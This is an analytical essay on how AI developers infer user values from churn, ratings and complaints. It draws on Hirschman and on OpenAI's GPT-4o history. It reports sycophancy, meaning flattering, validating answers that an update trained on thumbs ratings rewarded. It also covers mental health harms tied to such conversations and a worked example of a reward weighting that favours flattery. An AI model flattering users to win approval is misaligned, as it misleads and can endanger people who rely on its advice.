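# Exit and Voice: Learning What AI Users Value from Churn, Ratings and Complaints

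## Exit, voice and what an AI developer can see of its users

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, learn what their users value from two kinds of evidence. One is whether users stay, by renewing a subscription or coming back the next day, or leave, by cancelling or switching to another product. The other is what users say, whether they press thumbs-down under an answer, tell the assistant it has misread the question, write to support or complain in public. Developers use both kinds of evidence to train their models and to choose which version to release, so misreading it can affect how the product behaves.

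Social scientists call the two kinds exit and voice. The terms come from development economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is about how firms, public services and states recover when they start to get worse.

### Hirschman's distinction

Hirschman began with a firm whose product has got worse. Some customers stop buying it, which is exit. Others complain to the management or to someone with authority over it, which is voice. In *Effective Voice*, a study of how online communities govern themselves, Frey and Schneider (2020) point out that Hirschman and his successors mostly treated both as expressions of grievance. For AI assistants the terms need to be a little wider, so exit here includes using a product less as well as leaving it, and voice includes praise.

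Loyalty is an attachment that makes a customer slower to leave. It gives a customer who sees the product decline a reason to stay and try to get it fixed, so it discourages exit and encourages voice. This gives the firm time to hear what has gone wrong from people who still use the product. But loyalty also makes renewal rates harder to interpret, because a loyal user's renewed subscription may reflect attachment more than satisfaction.

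The book also argues that a firm needs a mixture of alert and inert customers. Alert customers notice a decline quickly and go, and the lost revenue warns the management. Inert customers notice late or put up with it, and their money keeps the firm alive while it finds the fault and mends it. If every customer were alert, the firm could fail before it had time to act; if every customer were inert, it would get no warning. So a certain amount of churn, the share of users who leave in a given period, is useful to a firm, and churn near zero may mean only that users have stopped paying attention. (The warning is also skewed if, as Hirschman feared, the most demanding customers leave first.)

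When users leave, a developer learns that something is wrong but not what. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), a follow-up article to his book of the same main title, first published in 1974, Hirschman contrasted the rich detail of voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thought the difference mattered most where producers do not yet know how to meet a new demand. His example was day care for small children, which people wanted before anybody knew how to provide it well, so the pressing need was to educate the producer. AI assistants are in a similar position. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. If those people had simply used ChatGPT less, OpenAI would have learned very little about what good personal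 advice from a machine looks like.

The same article also gives a reason to be careful with voice. Hirschman borrows a contrast from the economists Richard Nelson and Michael Krashinsky between oranges, where buyers are experts on what they like, and day care, whose quality parents find hard to judge. Many answers from an AI assistant are similarly hard for users to judge. Someone who asks for an explanation of a lab result usually lacks the knowledge to evaluate it, which is why they asked. Their feedback may describe tone and length in detail but contain nothing useful about whether the answer was correct.

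Exit can fail even to warn a company that its customers are unhappy. Hirschman describes dissatisfied customers who move back and forth between equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Subscribers who switch between two assistants every few months would produce this pattern. Both companies' subscriber totals would stay steady, so neither would learn that its users were unhappy.

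In the book, Hirschman treated exit as generally free, loyalty aside, and voice as costly. The later article revises both assumptions. Leaving can be expensive, he writes, when a firm has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs, since it would have to teach the next one from scratch. A user whose assistant holds two years of their history and instructions is in a similar position. The time, money, stored history or attachment a user loses by moving is the switching cost, and when it is high, the user has more reason to complain than to leave. People also sometimes find protest rewarding in itself, particularly when the public interest is at stake. Hirschman therefore expected customers to complain about an unsafe car but to stop buying an unattractive one.

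Some evidence links complaint to a lack of alternatives. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied tweets to major US airlines. Tweet volume rose when punctuality fell, especially in markets where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Complaint counts therefore depend on market position as well as quality, so comparing two companies by complaints alone is unreliable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o protests against the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, describes a more personal lack of alternatives. Users who thought of their AI companion as bound to ChatGPT could not imagine moving it to another provider, which left them with collective protest.

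### What the developer can observe

An AI developer can see far more of its users than most of the firms Hirschman had in mind could, because every message passes through its servers. The table lists the main signals, and its last column shows most of what makes them hard to interpret.

| Signal | Kind | What the developer records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | Exit | Date, plan, how long the user had paid | Whether the cause was quality, price, a rival or a finished project |
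| Lapsing | Exit | No visits for some chosen number of days | Whether the user has left or has no task at present |
| Using less | Exit | Fewer or shorter sessions | Whether answers got worse or got to the point sooner |
| Switching models | Exit | Which model the user chose instead, and when | Whether the user wanted accuracy, speed or a different manner |
| Abandoning a conversation | Exit | The last message, then nothing | Whether the user gave up or had what they came for |
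| Rating | Voice | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | What was right or wrong |
| Correcting | Voice | The user's own words, next to the answer they dispute | Whether the user is right |
| Reporting | Voice | A flag or a written complaint | How many others met the same fault and wrote nothing |
| Answering a survey | Voice | Replies to questions the developer chose | What people who ignored the survey think |
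| Protesting in public | Voice | Posts, petitions, press coverage | How many users agree |

When a user switches to a rival company, the developer sees only that they have stopped using its product. Switches between models inside one product are much easier to see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 included a router, which decides which of several models should answer each question, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models. With this kind of exit, the company keeps the customer and gains data. Frey and Schneider describe something similar on social platforms, where a user who quits one community in disgust may benefit the platform company by making its advertising profile of them more accurate.

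Usage is hard to interpret because a decline can be a good or a bad sign. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but also writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The two statements are compatible if the analyst separates how often users return from how long they stay. Shorter sessions could be a good sign if weekly return holds steady, but probably not if users also visit less often. Even then, a user may simply have finished the work they needed ChatGPT for, such as a thesis.

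Public complaints contain details that usage charts don't. After the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported users mourning the loss of favourite models and developers complaining of degraded performance, two problems that need different remedies. Complainants can still be wrong about causes, or have no way to know them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced that the automatic switching between models had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Only OpenAI could see that fault, though users could report its effects.

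A thumbs-down is the easiest form of voice on the list. In Hirschman's account, a complaint takes time, effort and perhaps money, whereas a thumbs-down takes one click and lets the user carry on with the conversation immediately. Users can therefore register reactions that nobody would have put in a letter, such as mild irritation at a long answer. But a thumbs-down without a comment is closer to exit than to a written complaint in how much it tells the developer. It identifies the response or conversation the user objected to, which a cancellation does not, but it doesn't give the reason, which might be a factual error, a refusal, a preachy tone or an unwelcome truth.

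A thumbs-down is also an odd kind of voice because it falls between two types that Frey and Schneider distinguish: affective voice, which tries to sway those in power, and effective voice, which binds them through a transparent process such as a vote. A thumbs-down can do more than a plea because it may alter a model's training without anyone reading it. But the user cannot see how much it counted, and the developer is free to ignore it.

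### Four meanings of "what users value"

The claim that a signal reveals what users value can mean at least four things, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about user data.

Approval in the moment is the user's reaction on reading the answer, measured by ratings and side-by-side choices between two responses. The choice to return is behaviour over days or months, measured by retention, the share of users still active after a given period. Considered judgement is what a user says about an interaction later, knowing how it turned out, and a developer can learn it only by going back and asking. Later effects are changes in the user's life, such as a debt paid off, a skill lost or a friendship repaired, whether or not the user notices them or connects them with the assistant.

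Suppose a man misses a promotion and writes a furious email to his manager. He asks an AI assistant whether the email is fair. The assistant calls it firm and justified, and corrects the grammar. He gives a thumbs-up and sends it. The manager replies coldly, so the man comes back the next day for help with his answer, and he returns most days that week as the quarrel grows. A month later he tells a friend he wishes the assistant had told him to sleep on it. Two years later he has a better job, which he looked for only because the quarrel had made the old one unbearable.

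Approval and return were both high, and return was high because of the bad advice. The user's considered judgement was negative, though the later effect was arguably good, by luck. A dashboard showing approval and return would have shown the conversation as a success on both measures.

Users also differ in how much they like the behaviour at issue. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people responded to scenarios of manipulative chatbot behaviour. Validating answers appealed to participants who wanted confidence or encouragement, even when the answers were somewhat deceptive. Others rejected the manipulation, and some planned to check facts elsewhere or tell the assistant to stop. An average approval rate hides this difference.

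Considered judgement is the best working measure of user welfare among the four. Unlike approval, it can take account of consequences, and it leaves the verdict with the user, whereas a developer that scored "later effects" itself would have to decide what a good life is. However, people judge advice by how things turned out, so they rate sound advice poorly when bad luck follows, and they never find out how a different answer would have worked out. Considered judgement is also slow and expensive to collect, which largely explains why developers rely on the cheaper signals.

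### How feedback changes a model

OpenAI says that it starts with a model pre-trained on large amounts of text, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many repetitions, the model moves towards whatever kind of response scores highly.

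People cannot score every response by hand, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that predicts the feedback a response would get. If the data are choices between two responses A and B, a standard method gives each response a score $r$ and assumes

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. With thumbs data, the target can simply be the probability of a thumbs-up. In either case, the reward model learns to predict approval in the moment, because that is what the data contain.

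Developers usually combine several reward signals, and OpenAI stresses that the signals' relative weights shape the result. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on a main signal for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, even though no one has told the model to flatter.

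Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by expert staff. It then runs an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions of the product. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the version rather than to the kind of people using it. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a recent example with 9,586 new users of one platform. Some users got a warm, empathetic persona and others a plainer one, both running on the same model. In the first session, the persona made no significant difference to people who had come to get a task done. Among people who came to socialise, a measure of how unpredictably they moved from one kind of request to another was 11.8% higher with the warm persona. People exploring a subject were 12.8% more likely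 to continue with the same kind of request when they had the warm persona. The experiment is good evidence that manner alone changes how people use an assistant, and that the effect differs between people. Random assignment does not show whether the wider or more persistent conversations benefited anyone.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its A/B tests compared model versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs data can therefore serve both as a reward in training and as a measure of whether the training worked. A model that has learned to win approval at the user's expense is likely to do well on that measure, so the test is a weak check on the error that the reward is most likely to introduce. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update based on positive user signals, despite the doubts of some expert testers. It withdrew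 the update within days for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

Usage can also determine how long a model stays available after release. In the post that Willison reproduced, Altman promised paying subscribers continued access to GPT-4o and said OpenAI would watch usage as it considered how long to keep older models. Usage figures for a model that a small group depends on heavily can look much like those for a model that hardly anyone wants.

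## What the different signals said about GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. It remained the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), longer than any other model except possibly the original. Over that period and the next six months, users rated GPT-4o, came back to it, wrote admiring emails about it, mocked it and organised to save it. Enough of this evidence is now public to compare what each kind suggested at the time with what people learned later.

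According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the choices for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

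### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who considered their conversations with ChatGPT extraordinary. The writers felt that it understood them better than any human did and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

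A support desk that sorted messages by tone would have filed these emails under praise, but their content was a warning sign. Someone who believes that a chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe has probably stopped checking what it tells them. Altman found the emails odd enough to ask some of his staff to look into them, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that they had alerted the company to a new kind of behaviour.

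The emails did not show how common such conversations were. OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Usage figures would not have revealed the problem either, because the updates of early 2025 increased use of ChatGPT, and people absorbed in conversations like these would have added to the increase.

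### The HH test

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, chose a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its public account, OpenAI does not give the size of either difference or the length of the test.

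The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off. They found that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too lavishly. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, while OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both could be true, since a Slack discussion is not a formal finding. The difference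 matters for judging the decision to launch, because managers who overrule a correct diagnosis are harder to excuse than those who overrule vague unease.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the impressions of a few experienced people, and it went with the test results.

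The gains in preference and daily return were weaker evidence than they looked. The two are measured separately, but flattery can raise both, so seeing both improve did little to rule out flattery as the cause. The testers' opinion was better evidence on this point because they judged how the model behaved, whether or not users enjoyed it.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints started right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, from The Decoder, quotes another user who asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to it than they realised. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt,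 the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

It is not clear why a model that did well with test users was ridiculed in public. The people who posted may have been more experienced or more critical than the average user. Test users also saw praise for their own ideas, which is pleasant and may seem deserved, whereas anyone scrolling through screenshots could see that ChatGPT was praising everybody. Or most users may have kept liking HH all weekend and never posted about it. Neither account gives ratings for HH after its release, so outsiders cannot choose between these explanations.

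The complaints were good evidence even if they came from a small minority, because a screenshot of ChatGPT endorsing a soggy cereal cafe shows the fault directly. A screenshot can't show how often the fault occurs, but users were reproducing it with very little effort.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible, but its success depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. HH had also done better on daily return, which a product team could easily mistake for a long-term measure. A better check would have been to ask users some weeks later what they thought of the advice they had received. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May mentions no such follow-up in its A/B tests or planned improvements. It does commit the company to testing for sycophancy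 before launch, and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, known internally as GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The outcry had been about HH, the version it withdrew, which changed ChatGPT's manner overnight. GG drew no comparable protest, perhaps because users had had a month to get used to it.

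Over the spring and summer, some people who used this flattering ChatGPT for many hours a day came to serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Cases that reporters collect can't show how common such crises were, or how many would have happened anyway. But people who come back every day count as successes in retention figures, even though OpenAI's study with MIT had found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average.

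### GPT-5 and the #Keep4o protest

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating. That October, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Still, many users wanted GPT-4o back. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. In a post reproduced in BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

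In April, vocal users complained about flattery, which the expert testers had also noticed. In August, many users complained about losing GPT-4o's warm manner, while the experts thought the cooler model was safer. Doing what complainants asked would have been right in April but might have been wrong in August. The August protesters also objected that OpenAI had removed the model without warning. Altman agreed that this was a mistake, and OpenAI could have fixed it without deciding whether GPT-4o was good for people.

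The discontent extended beyond one hashtag. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,000 Reddit posts about AI assistants, used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the model they mentioned, and compared the periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst shift for any OpenAI release. With GPT-5.1, complaints about removed features and lost trust subsided, but posts showed little new enthusiasm. People who post about AI on Reddit tend to be more technical than most users, so these figures may not hold for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

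Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* is the closest study of the protesters. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, all posted on X under #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% did both. Nearly three in five posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. The share of protesters who felt each way could therefore be quite different from these percentages, which describe what people wrote in short posts.

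Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Posts with such language were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Only 31 posts used strongly coercive words such as "forced", and 51.6% of them made rights claims. So some of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model, and a developer would have been wrong to treat all of it as demand for a warmer chatbot.

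Lai's explanation for the protest is that these users felt unable to leave. Besides seeing their companion as bound to ChatGPT (one wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui"), they had come to rely on the service for work and study. That would explain why few posts describe moving to another one. Wu found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, running to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, whereas 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was equivalent. (A language model did the classifying, and the checks on its reliability are still preliminary.)

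The argument is plausible, but #keep4o is a poor place to look for people who left, because someone who switched to Claude or Gemini in August had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag. Both samples would therefore contain few stories of switching even if many users had switched. A proper test of Lai's explanation would need cancellation records or a survey of former subscribers.

Sincere complaints can also misdescribe what changed. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT model generations, tested such claims and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, users may have noticed a real difference but misidentified it, in which case adding more empathetic phrases would not have fixed it.

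### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

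Six months earlier, HH had done well on almost the same measure, daily return. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", but a team can reach a 5% target by making answers either more useful or more flattering. The memo does not prove that anyone chose flattery. It also does not establish that the safer manner held growth back, since competitors were improving at the same time. The pressure continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that losing subscribers remained a problem.

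### The retirement of GPT-4o and the 0.1% figure

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

Most users could not have chosen it. When OpenAI brought the model back in August, it did so for the paid plans, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists as Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu. BGR confirms that free users had no access to older models. And most of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users were on the free plan, according to reporting that Search Engine Journal cites. OpenAI's notice does not say whether "users" means everyone or only those with access. If it means everyone, the share among people who had the option was

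$$\text{share among those with access} = \frac{0.1\%}{\text{fraction of users with access}}$$

If 5% of users had access, for example, 2% of those with access chose GPT-4o on a given day. If 10% had access, 1% of them did. Both shares are small, but they are 20 and 10 times the published figure, respectively.

The number of people is uncertain too. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. The Decoder suggests it could be hundreds of thousands, which fits better with the Times's report that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each day.

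OpenAI's own decisions probably lowered the figure as well. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so people had to select it. Wu recounts that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. That made GPT-4o less dependable for the people most attached to it, and some of them may have stopped using it. The figure also left out anyone who had cancelled in frustration and, on most days, anyone who used the model once a week for a creative project.

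A group can also be a small share of users and still matter. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people.

Low usage was probably not the only reason for the retirement. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer models. A California judge had just ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing by ChatGPT users. If safety was the real reason, the 0.1% figure indicates how many people the retirement would upset, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI was right to retire the model.

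The protest was largest when OpenAI was citing low use. Wu's count of daily posts peaked around the February retirement, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. In a press release, the #keep4o community rejected the charge of sycophancy and called GPT-4o a "cognitive prosthetic" that disabled users relied on. The campaign ran the supporting survey itself, so the near-unanimous results are unsurprising. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that other users tried to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers through OpenAI's API, which gives outside developers access to its models. These users were leaving ChatGPT while trying to keep the model. Lai's account of blocked exit does not allow for this option, though it takes some technical skill.

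OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from individual subscribers first. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular purposes.

### The evidence side by side

| Event | Use and ratings | What users wrote | What experts and staff thought |
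|---|---|---|---|
| Updates of early 2025 | Use of ChatGPT rose | Ecstatic emails to Altman | Altman asked staff to investigate |
| HH in testing, April 2025 | Users preferred it and returned daily more often | Nothing public yet | It felt off and was too validating |
| HH after release | Not published | Mockery and complaints about flattery | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | Turley wrote in October that it was not connecting with users | Protest at the loss of GPT-4o | Psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems |
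| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | 0.1% of users chose it each day | Posting under #keep4o peaked | Officials found its harms hard to contain |

HH did better on both user preference and daily return, yet it was bad enough that its developer withdrew it within days. One case can't show how often that happens. HH became public knowledge because the launch went wrong. Nobody publishes an account when testers have doubts about a model that turns out fine, so we can't use this case to judge how often a developer should let its testers overrule an A/B test.

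The case also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight they had given to exchanges users liked, but in its published account the company said only that several changes may each have contributed. Separating their effects would take experiments that change only the reward.

The largest gap in the evidence is how users judge GPT-4o on reflection. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was harming others in ways they did not want. A man in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide, while families are suing OpenAI over relatives who died. Reporters, lawyers and campaigners brought these accounts to the public, and the people they sought out, or who came forward, had unusually strong experiences of GPT-4o. The accounts provide very little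 evidence of how the millions who used it for recipes, essays and everyday advice would judge it now.

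## Measuring churn and retention

The main advantage of exit data is that nearly every user generates it, including people who never rate an answer or write to support. Most people who used GPT-4o for recipes and essays never posted about it, but all of them either returned to ChatGPT or stopped using it.

Renewing a subscription also costs money, whereas a thumbs-up is free, so a renewal is harder to dismiss as politeness or a passing mood. The decision to renew also reflects the user's whole experience. Someone who gives a tax calculation a good rating on Monday and finds a mistake in it on Thursday is unlikely to change the rating, but may well remember the mistake when the next payment is due.

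The argument from cost applies fully only to people who pay, because everyone else spends only time when they come back. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which used US credit and debit card records, found that only about 2.9% of consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026, nearly all of them for plans costing $30 a month or less.

Still, people who use these tools often do seem to value them more. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) ran online choice experiments to estimate how much money people would want in exchange for giving up generative AI. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of that amount, ahead of use at work and having a paid subscription. This supports counting return visits, but it compares different people, so it doesn't show that a new version is worth more to someone because it gets them to visit more often.

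In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also argued for counting daily, weekly and monthly return as a sign of usefulness, because people will want ChatGPT to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term if it helps them. Usefulness plausibly does bring people back, but habit or dependence may too, so high retention alone doesn't show that a product is useful. A more useful product can also get fewer visits. For example, OpenAI's post mentions an agent that can book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox without the user being in the app.

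### Allowing for users who have just joined

Retention looks like a matter of simple division, but some users joined too recently for anyone to know whether they will stay.

Suppose a developer has signed up 1,000 subscribers and wants to know what share stay for two months. In their first month, 100 cancel. Of the 900 who remain, 400 joined so recently that the developer has only one month of data on them. Of the other 500, 50 cancel in their second month.

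With 150 cancellations among 1,000 subscribers, a naive calculation gives 85% retention. This is too high because it treats 400 people who haven't yet had a second month as if they had stayed through it. Leaving those 400 out gives 150 cancellations among 600 people, or 75% retention, which is too low because it still counts recent joiners who cancelled but excludes those who stayed.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and the standard solution, survival analysis, works for subscribers too. It takes each month separately and counts only the people whom the developer could observe in that month. In the first month 900 of 1,000 stayed, and in the second 450 of 500 did, so

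$$\text{two-month retention} = \left(1-\frac{100}{1000}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{50}{500}\right) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$$

For longer periods, the analyst multiplies in one such factor for each further month. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

The method assumes that the 400 recent joiners will cancel in their second month at the same rate as the earlier ones. That may be wrong if a half-price offer or a much-publicised launch brought them in. The developer can avoid this problem by calculating a separate curve for each month's joiners, but then has to wait for enough data to complete the newest curves.

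Published growth figures can hide the same problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The sample covers accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months, so the figure doesn't describe later joiners. OpenAI doesn't say whether people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then count as sending zero messages. If it left them out, some of the increase may come from light users leaving.

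### Why published retention figures disagree

Egan and colleagues put annual retention at 20% to 45%, depending on the provider. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports from the same research that 77% of first-time OpenAI subscribers were still paying after one month, 65% after three, 55% after six and about 45% after twelve. About 30% of Anthropic's remained after a year. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70% in the same data.

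OpenAI lost 23% of new subscribers in the first month, but only about 18% of those who reached six months left over the next six. Some subscribers may grow more attached over time, but churn can fall like this even if nobody does. Suppose half of new subscribers have a 20% chance of leaving each month and the other half have a 2% chance. Churn is 11% in the first month and about 3% in the thirteenth, because by then most of the first group have left.

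For this reason, a retention figure depends heavily on who was in the group at the start. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which uses emailed receipts, found that 80.4% of people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. The 55% in the card data is lower, but it describes people on their first subscription, while YipitData started with everyone who was paying on 31 December, including long-standing subscribers. A fairer comparison is with subscribers in the card data who had already lasted six months, about 82% of whom lasted another six.

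Other estimates are harder to reconcile. The venture capital firm a16z (2025) put twelve-month retention at 68% for recent ChatGPT subscribers, far above 45%. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, from January 2025, cites an estimate of 71% retention after six months.

| Figure from | People followed | Period | Still paying for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faisal, from card data | First-time subscribers | 6 months | 55% |
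| Faisal, from card data | First-time subscribers | 12 months | About 45% |
| PYMNTS | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | 6 months | 71% |
| YipitData | Existing subscribers not paying for Claude | 6 months | 80.4% |
| a16z | Recent subscribers | 12 months | 68% |

Measurement error probably explains part of the gap. YipitData treats a direct subscription as active for up to 400 days unless it observes a cancellation, and it acknowledges that it may miss some, which would make retention look too high. Card records can make retention look too low, because a subscriber who changes cards or starts paying through an app store may look like someone who has left. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that, to reduce this risk, the card study's main analysis used only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. Those records are more likely to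 come from the person's main card, but they still miss payments made elsewhere. OpenAI has the exact retention figure for its own subscribers and could settle the matter by publishing it with a definition.

### Paying for several assistants at once

A person can also leave one assistant gradually while paying for two. Egan and colleagues found that subscribing to more than one service was common but had declined as the services' capabilities expanded. Consumers also had much weaker preferences for any particular provider than for AI in general. But in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), Jonathan Gropper, an attorney who runs a non-profit that tracks AI systems, said that advanced users keep several subscriptions because the services have different strengths. Both could be right, since advanced users are a minority of subscribers.

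YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, about two-thirds still paid for both, 24.7% paid only for Claude, and 5.0% paid only for ChatGPT. Among these users, who could compare the two products directly, about five times as many kept only Claude as kept only ChatGPT. But they had all chosen to pay for a rival to ChatGPT before the study began, so they may already have been leaning away from it, and there was a boycott of ChatGPT midway through the period.

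Retention also misses changes in use among people who use both services. Someone who moves nine-tenths of their questions to Claude but keeps paying for ChatGPT still counts as retained by OpenAI. The number of messages per subscriber would show the change, though it could also fall for other reasons.

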